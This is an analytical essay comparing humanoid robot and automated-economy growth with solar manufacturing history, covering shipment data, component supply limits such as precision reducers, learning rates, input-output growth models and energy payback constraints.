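According to Counterpoint Research, 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. More than 60% went to entertainment, performances, research and "data production", in which people operate robots to record examples for training AI models. Another 19% served or guided customers, for example in shops and unstaffed pharmacies. IDC found in April that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

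TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a very different split, with over 70% of humanoids in industrial and commercial use. The difference may be mostly in labelling, since a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance at an opening could count as either "commercial" or "entertainment".

Even robots in factories may not be replacing much labour. The International Federation of Robotics says that many humanoids still need a human to control them remotely, and that companies lack a strong business case for them, particularly in industry.

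Demand for robots used to produce data is particularly hard to extrapolate. Companies buy them because they expect the data to make later robots useful. Much larger orders should follow if it does, but otherwise companies will have little reason to keep buying, and even growing orders could disappear within a year or two.

The use of robots for useful work is growing, but probably not as fast as some forecasts assume. In its report on 2025, Counterpoint Research predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics took about a quarter of that share. In August the company said more cautiously that service and industrial uses would become the main source of growth over the next five years. Most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and other public venues.

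### How long would 10 million a year take?

Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million is a 625-fold increase, or 9.3 doublings. The table applies several of the growth rates above, starting first from 2025 output and then from the 54,000 humanoids that companies may ship in 2026.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years from 16,000 | Years from 54,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar module capacity, 2010–2024 | 2.6 years | 24 | 20 |
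| Solar module capacity, 2004–2010 | 1.35 years | 12.5 | 10 |
| Quadruped output, 2022–2025 | 10 months | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Humanoid output, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 4.6 | 3.8 |

One solar growth rate gives a timeline twice as long as the other because the two rates come from different stages of the industry's growth. Doubling annual output from 16,000 robots requires another 16,000, which two factories could make if each reached Agility's target of 10,000 a year. The parts for those robots would be a small fraction of what suppliers already sell to other industries. Doubling from 5 million requires another 5 million robots, and by then suppliers have to double their output too.

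Customers would also have to spend far more. At $20,000 each, 10 million robots a year would cost $200 billion, about three times the value of all solar modules shipped in 2025. Morgan Stanley puts China's humanoid market at $2 billion in 2026. Solar buyers largely avoided such an increase after 2014 because prices fell almost as fast as volumes rose. Robot prices may also be falling as volumes rise. Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over 5,000 in all of 2025. But its revenue in the first nine months rose by only 56%, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree also sells quadrupeds, so the comparison is rough.

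Solar went through both stages. Starting in 2004, its capacity took about 19 years to grow 625-fold. If humanoid output followed the same path from 2025, it would reach 10 million a year around 2044.

A small industry doesn't always grow fast. Solar module capacity doubled only about every two and a half years between 1993 and 2004, when the industry was even smaller. Growth sped up only after German subsidies created a large market. Humanoid production is growing quickly without much of a market for the robots' labour. If humanoids become good enough to earn back their cost, the early-boom rate is a better starting point than solar's long-run average, at least until output reaches a few hundred thousand a year. If they don't, even the slowest row of the table could be too optimistic.

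### Is a robot anything like a solar cell?

A solar cell has no moving parts, and factories make tens of billions of them a year. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 reducers, plus motors, screws, cameras, a battery and sensors that measure the force and angle at each joint. All of these have to work together while the robot walks and handles objects.

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) offers a way to judge how much such differences matter. It compares 12 low-carbon technologies and explains why some became cheaper much faster than others by how complex the design is and how much each unit has to be customised for its user or location. Very complex technologies take a long time to improve because they are hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university. Malhotra and Schmidt warn that learning rates might turn out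 substantially lower than early experience suggests when complexity and customisation are both high.

Robots are much more complex than solar cells, so every joint has to be very reliable. If a robot has 30 joints and each has a 99% chance of lasting a year, the chance that all of them last is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Raising that to 97% requires joints that each have a 99.9% chance. But a humanoid is much easier to test than a power station. The manufacturer can run one until something breaks, then change the design of the next batch.

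The effect of customisation is harder to judge. Industrial arms are a discouraging precedent, because their sales grow slowly even though they are mature and fairly standard products. The market still has room to grow, since the world's factories average 152 robots per 10,000 employees while South Korea's have 1,066, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). One likely reason for the slow growth is that somebody has to choose tools for each arm, program it and arrange the production line around it. The federation expects easier programming and integration to reduce the cost of this work.

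A robot that could learn any manual job would largely remove this problem, because factories could make one standard body and customers could adapt it through software. Robots would then be much more like solar panels. Most humanoid applications are still specialised, so how well the comparison holds depends more on progress in AI than on manufacturing.

Robots look very much like solar panels by another criterion, granularity. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "granular" technologies, which are small, cheap and modular, from "lumpy" ones such as nuclear power stations. Producers expand a granular technology by making more units rather than bigger ones. Wilson's later talk, *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (2023), listed their advantages, including faster deployment, quicker learning and lower risk.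 A humanoid robot is clearly granular, since a customer can try one before ordering a hundred, and a failed model costs its maker far less than a failed reactor.

Industrial robot arms are granular too, but granularity alone does not make an industry grow fast. The research institute IIASA (2020), summarising the study, says the advantages hold only under certain conditions. Its examples of granular technologies include solar panels and batteries, but also heat pumps, whose manufacturers have expanded slowly.

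### Which parts would run out first?

Denain and Rivière compared the world's current output of each major component with the amount a robot needs. Most parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras, tens of billions of bearings and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, enough for a hundred times as many robots as today.

Precision reducers are the scarcest components. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a compact gearbox that makes the movement slower and stronger. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. There are enough strain wave gears, which fit into tight spaces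 such as wrists, for about a million.

The table shows the limits for the scarcer parts and how far each would have to expand to supply 10 million humanoids a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year from current supply | Expansion needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
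| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 7-fold |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2,500,000 | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3-fold |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2-fold |

These limits are too high in assuming that robot makers could buy the entire supply. Other customers will still need many of these parts, and quadrupeds use reducers too. But the limits may also leave out some existing production, because public data on screws, sensors and motors is scarce. Factories may already make more of them than Denain and Rivière could count, which would make the limits too low.

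At the current pace, humanoid makers would reach the reducer limit fairly soon. If shipments doubled every seven months from 54,000 a year, they would pass 500,000 a year in less than two years. The first few doublings could be much easier than later ones because robot makers can compete for existing reducers until they reach the limit, but after that they have to wait for new reducer factories.

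Production of more dexterous robots would hit the limit earlier. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If most companies copied that design, Denain and Rivière think the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. They also warn that fingers need much smaller reducers than other joints, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough. But robots for warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands. The American company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers by improving the software.

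### How fast could reducer makers expand?

Reducers are difficult to make, but less so than computer chips, because their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres and their factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already taking business from the Japanese companies that led the industry, by accepting lower profit margins and investing heavily. They also work near robot makers and other suppliers, which lets them improve designs quickly.

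Denain and Rivière think reducer output could reasonably double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand for robots surged, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million.

China's polysilicon capacity doubled about every 17 months once a shortage had raised prices. Reducer output would have to double at almost exactly the same pace to grow tenfold between April 2026, when Denain and Rivière published their estimates, and the end of 2030. A 30-fold increase would require doubling every 11 or 12 months, faster than polysilicon capacity grew even with high prices and generous credit.

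The lower figure therefore seems realistic if reducer makers expect large orders and start building early. They might do better, since polysilicon plants are bigger and slower to build than most machine shops. But the polysilicon boom started with a product that already had a large market, while reducer makers would have to invest before it was clear that most robots were worth buying. They also know that many polysilicon companies built too much capacity and lost money.

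### How many robots could factories make in 2030?

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They estimate how many robots per year factories could be making three years later.

| Annual production rate, end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Close to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
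| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The scenario assumes that humanoid production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Late-2026 shipments are consistent with that. To get there from the third quarter's annual rate of 64,000, output would need to double about every ten months, and it has been growing faster than that.

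Their historical comparison alone, which includes wartime production, would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They chose lower numbers because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. Reducer suppliers would also need time to expand.

Even the cautious range of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year is well above what solar's growth rates would give. Starting from 200,000 a year, production would reach about 450,000 after three years at solar's 2010 to 2024 rate, or about 930,000 at its early-boom rate. To reach 1.5 to 3 million in that time, production would have to double every 9 to 12 months, and to reach 5 to 10 million, every six to eight months. IDC's forecast of 510,000 for 2030, which doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough, is close to the 450,000 from solar's 2010 to 2024 rate.

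Factory space would be a large but manageable problem. Denain and Rivière assume that Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory will achieve 60% of its production target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, similar to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, which they compare to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that building the factories would take 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

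The assumption about Agility is generous, since the factory would have to make at least 12 times as many robots as it does now. The similarity to car plants makes the assumption more believable, but a humanoid has more joints to assemble and calibrate than a car.

### How cheap could robots become?

Production can keep doubling only if enough people want to buy the robots, which depends on the price. Todd starts with about 10,000 robots a year at a cost of $100,000 each and applies a learning rate of 20%, based on solar, so each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. Increasing production a thousandfold takes ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $10,000. Humanoids contain about a tenth as much material as a car, so he thinks they could eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement remain difficult to make.

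The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, and he chose 20% as a reasonable middle value.

| Learning rate | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5%, low end of Todd's range | $60,000 |
| 9%, individual battery makers | $39,000 |
| 20%, Todd's assumption | $11,000 |
| 26%, solar modules | $5,000 |
| 40%, high end of Todd's range | $600 |

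Malhotra and Schmidt's findings are a reason to expect robot costs to fall less with each doubling of production than solar panel costs have. Another forecast gives some support to Todd's figure. Morgan Stanley's 2030 estimates for China imply an average price of about $34,000 at 446,000 robots a year, and Todd's curve gives $29,000 at the same volume, though both prices are projections.

A low learning rate would reduce demand less if robots are durable and work all the time. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $0.40 an hour, before maintenance and electricity. A $39,000 robot used the same way costs about $1.50 an hour. But if the $39,000 robot works 40 hours a week and wears out after a year, it costs nearly $19 an hour, which is more than many people earn. How long robots last and how much of the day they can work may matter as much as how quickly they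 become cheaper.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

Todd estimates that converting the world's car factories might allow production of about a billion robots a year in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars annually. At 1,500 kilograms each, that comes to 135 billion kilograms of vehicles. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, and Todd assumes that factories could convert their capacity with 50% efficiency:

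135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

He presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a world where robots can truly substitute for human workers, and he asks readers who know about manufacturing to check it. If companies can't use car factories, he expects the scale-up to take much longer, because large industries typically take decades to build.

To grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years, production would have to double every 3.6 months throughout, a 100,000-fold increase. That pace is faster than American synthetic rubber production grew in the Second World War.

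Weight is also a poor measure of manufacturing capacity. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple parts, while an 80-kilogram robot has dozens of powered joints. Judging by floor space instead, if a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot and a car factory makes 0.1 cars, plants that now assemble 90 million cars could make about 80 million humanoids. That is a tenth of Todd's figure, and car production would have to stop. Todd's calculation also implicitly includes the factories that supply car parts. Companies could convert those too, but the factories would need different machines to make robot joints.

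One reader who objected to the estimate argued that factories are rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and one missing part can stop production. The reader also compared humanoids to surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which people build slowly in small numbers, and predicted that scaling up would take 20 years. The point about suppliers is strong, but the comparison with hand-built machines is weaker now that AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has made 20,000 robots, as the Global Times reported in October 2026.

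Reducers show how serious the supply problem could be. Building a billion humanoids a year to Denain and Rivière's design would require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current annual output. Reaching that level would take 11 doublings, or more than 15 years at the pace of China's polysilicon boom. Batteries would be much easier to supply. If each robot carried 2 kilowatt-hours, for illustration, a billion robots would need about as many batteries as the world now makes in a year, and battery factories already have a great deal of idle capacity.

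Converted car plants could still make a large difference at a smaller scale. Half of them would have enough floor space to build about 40 million humanoids a year. But that many humanoids would need 80 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, so the plants would be partly empty until suppliers made enough reducers.

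## Would an automated economy grow faster or slower than these industries did?

An automated economy would probably grow more slowly than solar manufacturing at first and faster later. In the most detailed model, a fully automated American economy takes four to five years to double its electricity supply, and about half as long to double it again. Solar manufacturing capacity doubled every 2.7 years on average. The model's figures are estimates of how fast such an economy could grow if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested much of the output.

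### How fast could American factories copy themselves?

Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought gives the simplest estimate. They reason that a $1 billion factory could copy itself in a year if it made $1 billion of new factories and machines in that time. In 2022, American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, which is the value of what they made minus the cost of what they bought from other industries. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years.

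The note gives both figures in billions, which must be an error, because the solar factory that Tesla plans near Houston would alone cost $10.1 billion, almost twice the note's total for all factories in the United States. The error doesn't affect the ratio between the two figures.

Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the doubling time slightly to allow for construction delays. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they think that running factories day and night would more than offset the cost of replacing that labour. Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of about a year or less.

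The calculation leaves out two effects that partly cancel. New machines can start working before the whole set is finished. If each one started as soon as it was built, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6 / 5.4, or 48% a year, and double in 1.4 years. But some output has to replace worn-out equipment. If, for illustration, 8% of capital wore out each year, the rate would fall to 40% and capital would double in 1.7 years.

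Forethought's second approach is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that worked around the clock, twice as productively as an average labourer, could do work worth about $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Doubling the number of robots would take longer because they would need new factories. If production doubled every year, a company that normally recovers a factory's cost over ten years would have to recover it in one, so the factory would add ten times as much to the cost of each robot. After allowing for this and for cheap AI labour, Forethought again estimates a doubling time of about a year, though it puts less weight on this method.

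Overall, it concludes more cautiously that robots would at first take a few years to double. It reaches this conclusion partly because products such as solar panels have doubled about every two years, so the solar record can't serve as an independent check.

Both methods also assume that nobody consumes anything. In a reply to a reader, Forethought acknowledges that people consume about 80% of output today, and that doublings would take five times as long if that share stayed the same.

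### What if every industry has to grow together?

Factories can't multiply for long without more mines, steelworks and power stations. To include these, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The paper assumes that machines do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. It then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, known as the von Neumann growth rate.

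In an economy with a single product, the calculation would be

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up $0.40 of materials and energy, wears out $0.10 of equipment and requires $1 of capital. Half the output is then available for expansion. If all of it is reinvested, the economy grows at a continuously compounded rate of 50% a year and doubles every 1.4 years.

With 400 industries, a, d and k become tables of numbers, A, D and K, and output becomes a list, x, of how much each industry makes:

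x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Each industry has to make exactly enough to supply the materials, replacements and new capital that all the industries need. Only one mix of industries does this with every industry producing something, and that mix gives the maximum growth rate. In that mix, machinery would make up 17% of American output, up from 1.1% today, and construction almost 20%, up from under 5%.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds more realistic assumptions. Emergency utilisation means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, and stop only for maintenance and similar interruptions. The rates are continuously compounded, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

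| Assumptions, each added to those above | Emergency utilisation | Current utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 a year (doubles in 0.8 years) | 0.61 (1.1 years) |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 0.51 (1.4 years) |
| Equipment takes a month to arrive and buildings six months | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.45 (1.5 years) |
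| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.23 (3.0 years) |

The cost of robots affects growth less than one might expect. Binder assumes that each robot body costs $30,000, and his unrounded growth rate at emergency utilisation is 0.788 a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double every year and a half.

Consumption and working hours matter more. In the bottom right corner of the table, the automated economy doubles every three years, slightly more slowly than solar did, so full automation alone doesn't guarantee faster growth.

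Replacing fossil fuels would also slow growth. Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. Neither figure includes construction delays. In his later article, Binder puts the doubling time closer to two years than one at today's costs. Growth on solar power may be even slower, because four hours of storage won't keep a factory running all night. The economy would need more batteries or have to leave some machines idle after dark.

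### Why is the first doubling slower?

These growth rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of products. Today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift from today's mix to the faster-growing one, using 71 broader industries and keeping people's consumption at its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes relatively little of either. Electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years to double at emergency utilisation, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Realistic construction delays raise this to about four years, and realistic consumption raises it to between four and five. If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to start working, utilities double in 4.3 years and double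 again in another 2.3.

Raising the savings rate above about 70% does little to speed up growth, because the limit is then how fast the machinery, metal and construction industries can expand. Scrapping or converting existing capital saves a few months at most, since people are using most of it and much of the rest is housing.

In this model, the number of robots grows much faster than electricity, from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years. This is because robots are a small part of the economy and their production can draw on the rest of it.

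Doubling a country's electricity supply in four years means adding an average of 25% of today's supply each year, far more than solar has ever added. In the study of national growth curves by Cherp and colleagues, solar typically added 0.6% a year at its peak, and even in Chile it added only 1.8%. But most of those countries already had enough electricity, so they had little reason to build that fast.

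Storage, power lines and installation would be bigger obstacles than the supply of panels. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) estimates that a kilowatt of rooftop panels in central Europe generates about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year. At that yield, the module factories standing at the end of 2024 could make enough panels in one year to generate about 1,550 terawatt-hours annually. The United States generates roughly 4,300 a year, so about three years of full production could double its supply. Most of the factories are in China, however, and Binder's model allows no increase in imports.

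### Is the solar record too slow?

The argument for treating solar and battery growth as a lower bound on an automated economy's growth is that these industries could have grown faster. *Revisiting Thin Silicon for Photovoltaics* (2019) models solar growth as limited by demand or manufacturing capacity, whichever is lower. At an operating margin of 5%, manufacturers earn so little that growth is nearly impossible. An automated economy that needed ever more machines might escape both limits, and it would never run short of workers.

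There is strong evidence that demand limited how fast these industries grew. Both solar booms ended because sales fell short of expectations, and production grew much faster when a product was scarce. For example, China's polysilicon capacity doubled about every 17 months after the shortage of 2021.

Profits also limited growth. The American factory that Powell and colleagues modelled would have needed more than three and a half years to pay for a second factory from its own cash, whereas its total sales would have covered the cost in less than ten months. Most of the sales money went to suppliers, workers, lenders and the government, who spent much of it on other things. In Binder's model, everything goes into growth. But ten months is too short for a whole economy, because the suppliers would have to copy their factories as well.

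The evidence that a lack of labour limited growth is weaker. Weak demand is enough to explain the slowdowns in China, even if there was no shortage of workers. Labour mattered more in countries that were starting from scratch. Indian solar companies waited for Chinese technicians, and new battery plants in Europe and America lacked workers who knew how to find faults. Automation might therefore help other countries catch up with China more than it would have helped China.

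An automated economy would escape the demand limit only if its owners wanted it to keep growing. Binder thinks competition would make them want this. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one consumed half its output instead of reinvesting it, the other would be producing more than twice as much after two years. Binder's prediction about how rivals would behave is plausible, but input-output tables can't establish it. Solar investors also competed fiercely, but they stopped building when they expected to lose money.

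### Did solar grow by borrowing from a larger economy?

The opposite argument is that solar's growth rate is an upper limit on how fast an automated economy could grow. Solar modules shipped in 2025 were worth about $64 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of the world economy. An industry that small could take glass, aluminium, electricity and engineers from the rest of the economy without causing general shortages. It bought its early silicon from suppliers to the computer-chip industry and its early machines from American and European companies. If every industry tried to double at once, none could rely on spare supplies from the others.

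Solar's growth has not put much strain on mineral supplies. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (2015) found that even if silicon panels supplied all the world's electricity by 2030, silicon production would not have to grow faster than metals production has in the past. Some other solar technologies would need metals whose production is harder to expand. But producers achieved those past growth rates one metal at a time, while most other industries were growing slowly.

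Binder's model counters much of this argument, since it requires every industry to double and still gives a doubling time of just over a year. He expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. In total, the extra costs of mining minerals would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil and gas matter much more. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed ten times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.32 a year.

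The model is less reliable for particular parts and materials. Its 400 industries are averages measured in dollars, so a shortage of precision reducers would not show up within their much larger category. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that input-output tables can describe supply chains, but nobody has tested them on an economy that doubles every year.

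The ceiling argument therefore works best for the first doubling of the whole economy. Even in Binder's model, that doubling is slower than solar's average. The argument doesn't apply while robotics is a small industry, because it can draw inputs from the rest of the economy, as solar did. It is weaker for later doublings, when the economy already makes more of the machines and metals it needs.

### How does energy limit growth?

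Energy is the clearest case of the solar industry drawing on the rest of the economy. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University compared the electricity generated by all the world's solar panels with the energy used to make and install new ones. Around 2008 the industry used 75% more energy than its panels produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) reports that most of that energy came from fossil fuels. Dale and Benson thought the industry had probably become a net producer in 2012.

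A short calculation shows why fast growth can cause a deficit. Suppose a panel takes T years to generate the energy used to make it, and all existing panels together generate E a year. If the number of panels grows at a rate g, making the new ones takes g × T × E a year. This leaves

net energy = E × (1 − gT)

Net energy is positive only if g is less than 1/T. The formula leaves out worn-out panels, which are few when most of the stock is new.

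In 2008, the growth rate of the stock of solar panels multiplied by their energy payback time (gT) was about 1.75. Solar output doubled every 1.4 years between 2004 and 2010, a growth rate of about 0.5 per year. If the stock was growing at the same rate, the payback time would have been about three and a half years. By 2012, panels took less energy to make. Module output also stopped growing that year, which helped the industry out of its energy deficit.

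The energy payback time of solar panels is now about a year, depending on location, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026). A payback time of one year limits continuous growth to a rate of 1 a year, or a doubling every 8.3 months.

| Growth rate of solar panels in use | Doubling time | Share of their energy needed to make more panels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 a year, about solar's long-run average | 2.7 years | 26% |
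| 0.45, Binder's solar and battery economy | 1.5 years | 45% |
| 0.59, Binder's economy with delays | 1.2 years | 59% |
| 0.79, Binder's economy without delays | 0.9 years | 79% |
| 1.00 | 8.3 months | 100% |

An economy that ran on solar power would also need energy for mines, steelworks, robots and homes, so it could not get close to the last row. If at most half of the energy could go to making panels, the number of panels could double no faster than every 1.4 years.

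Delays lower the limit further, because factories use energy before the panels they make generate any. With a six-month delay, factories must already be making the panels needed for the larger stock six months later, so the condition becomes g × T × e^(0.5g) < 1. With T = 1, the maximum growth rate falls to 0.70 per year, a doubling about once a year.

Location matters just as much. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports payback times from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada for the same Chinese-made panel. The fastest possible doubling time is therefore four months in India and 12 months in Canada.

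These payback times may be too short for an economy with no fossil fuels. IEA PVPS's *Task 12 Life Cycle Assessment Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the usual definition counts non-renewable energy. This definition credits each unit of solar electricity with the fuel a power station would have burned to produce it, which is often two or three units. That is reasonable if panel factories run on electricity, but if they burn fuel for heat, solar power may have to replace that fuel unit for unit, and the panels would take longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

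Beck estimates that making and installing a kilowatt of rooftop panels takes 1.7 megawatt-hours of energy, which the panels would generate in about one and a half years in central Europe. Studies that include more of the supply chain typically give 3.5 to 4 megawatt-hours, or more than three years of generation. That would limit doubling to every two years or longer, close to the solar industry's growth rate in its recent boom. The true limit is probably less strict, because manufacturers already use electricity for part of the work.

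Storage could be a bigger problem. Beck calculates the energy return (the electricity a system delivers over its life divided by the energy invested in it) for an illustrative mix of 80% wind and 20% solar. Without storage, the return is 10.7 to 16. With 24 hours of batteries, it falls to between 0.7 and 2.3, so the system might never return the energy invested in it. With seasonal hydrogen storage, the return is 3.4 to 7.7, which over a 30-year life means an energy payback time of roughly four to nine years. That is too long to sustain even solar's historical growth rate.

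Beck's case is unusually demanding because it requires reliable power through dark, windless central European winters. A fast-growing economy could build in sunny deserts and do its most energy-intensive work during the day. It would need fewer batteries but more factories, since some would stand idle at night.

### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI might help most with getting new factories to work properly. Binder's model allows for construction delays but assumes that a finished plant produces at full capacity, whereas a new battery plant can take years to get close, especially if its owner is inexperienced. Combining his rate of 0.59 with the ramp-up formula for battery factories gives

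g = 0.59 × (1 − e^(−gR)) / (gR)

where R is the number of years a plant takes to reach full output. A one-year ramp-up lengthens the economy's doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.5, and a five-year ramp-up lengthens it to 2.3. The true effect would be slightly larger, because half-used equipment still wears out.

Much of the delay in ramping up a factory comes from not knowing why products fail, and AI could help to find out. It could compare readings from every machine, suggest causes and guide inexperienced workers through repairs. AI systems could also share what they learned in one plant with every other plant. The high yields of Chinese battery factories show how much new producers could improve.

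Faster construction would help less. Binder estimates that materials are tied up for an average of about half the construction time, because builders don't use them all on the first day. In his model, cutting construction from two years to six months shortens the doubling time from about 14 months to 11, if equipment arrives without delay. Chinese companies already build factories in six to 12 months, so AI would have less time to save there than in the West.

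Forethought expects much larger gains from AI-directed human workers, even before robots replace them. It multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from more manual workers to get roughly ten times today's physical output. Evidence from solar and battery factories suggests the gains in construction would be smaller. Western plants typically cost about twice as much as Chinese ones and take about twice as long to build, and differences in wages and regulations explain part of that gap.

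AI could also design better products and machines. Forethought estimates that robot numbers would double between one and five times before better technology doubled their growth rate. Solar technology improved at a similar pace, with a 26% learning rate that halves the price after 2.3 doublings of cumulative production. But solar's growth slowed. Capacity doubled every 1.35 years from 2004 to 2010 and every 1.9 years from 2019 to 2024, even though factories had become much cheaper. Weak demand may explain the slowdown, so it doesn't disprove Forethought's estimate, but it does show that better technology doesn't automatically speed up growth.

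Some production steps depend on chemistry or heat and would take time however good the planning was. Concrete takes weeks to reach its full design strength, and battery makers store new cells for days or weeks to find faulty ones. Such delays hardly matter to an economy that doubles once a year. In Binder's model, a delay of about five weeks for all equipment adds only two and a half weeks to the doubling time. The delays would matter far more if the economy were doubling every few weeks.

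Commissioning a chemical plant, such as one that makes polysilicon, is slower. AI could simulate the plant and train its operators in advance, but the operators would still have to heat it, purify the first batches and fix whatever went wrong. Companies compensated for this delay after 2020 by building many plants at the same time.

Power grids could delay the first doubling considerably. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, large transformers two to four years and gas turbines up to about seven. Even if planning for a line started on the first day, the line might therefore open after electricity supply was due to double. AI could plan routes and prepare applications quickly, but it can't shorten a court case or persuade local opponents. The waits for turbines and transformers are partly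 due to backlogs of orders, which more factories could reduce, as happened with polysilicon.

Solar is a poor test of how fast mining could expand because silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. New mines for other materials often take more than a decade from discovery to production. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and other structures, which may be reasonable for factories but is very optimistic for mines and power lines.

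### How likely is growth this fast?

The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder objected that Binder's models show what is possible but give very little evidence of what is likely. That is a fair description of the growth rates, which are maximums for an economy that uses today's production methods. Binder considers the rates conservative because he leaves out new technology, but an economy could also fall well short of the maximum, as today's does.

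There is more agreement about what would happen if machines could do all the work. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. Forecasters therefore need to estimate separately how likely full automation is, and the solar record helps little with that.

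Partial automation might be enough for production to double several times. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those whose tasks were automated could move into the remaining jobs. The battery industry gives some reason for doubt, because if the remaining task were working out why a production line kept failing, most of those workers would first need years of training.

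Slow reinvestment would delay the growth but not prevent it. In Binder's model, utilities still double within seven years if the economy saves 30% of its output and new capital takes a year to start working. That is less than half as fast as solar capacity grew, but it would be extraordinarily fast for a country's whole electricity supply.

Governments could also slow or block growth. Binder doubts that they could stop an industrial explosion for long, because any country that allowed it would become far richer than the rest. The history of solar partly supports him, since China kept building factories while other countries lost most of theirs. But once production is concentrated in one country, its government can slow growth elsewhere. China has reportedly blocked exports of advanced solar machinery to Tesla, and it could do the same with the machines that make robots.
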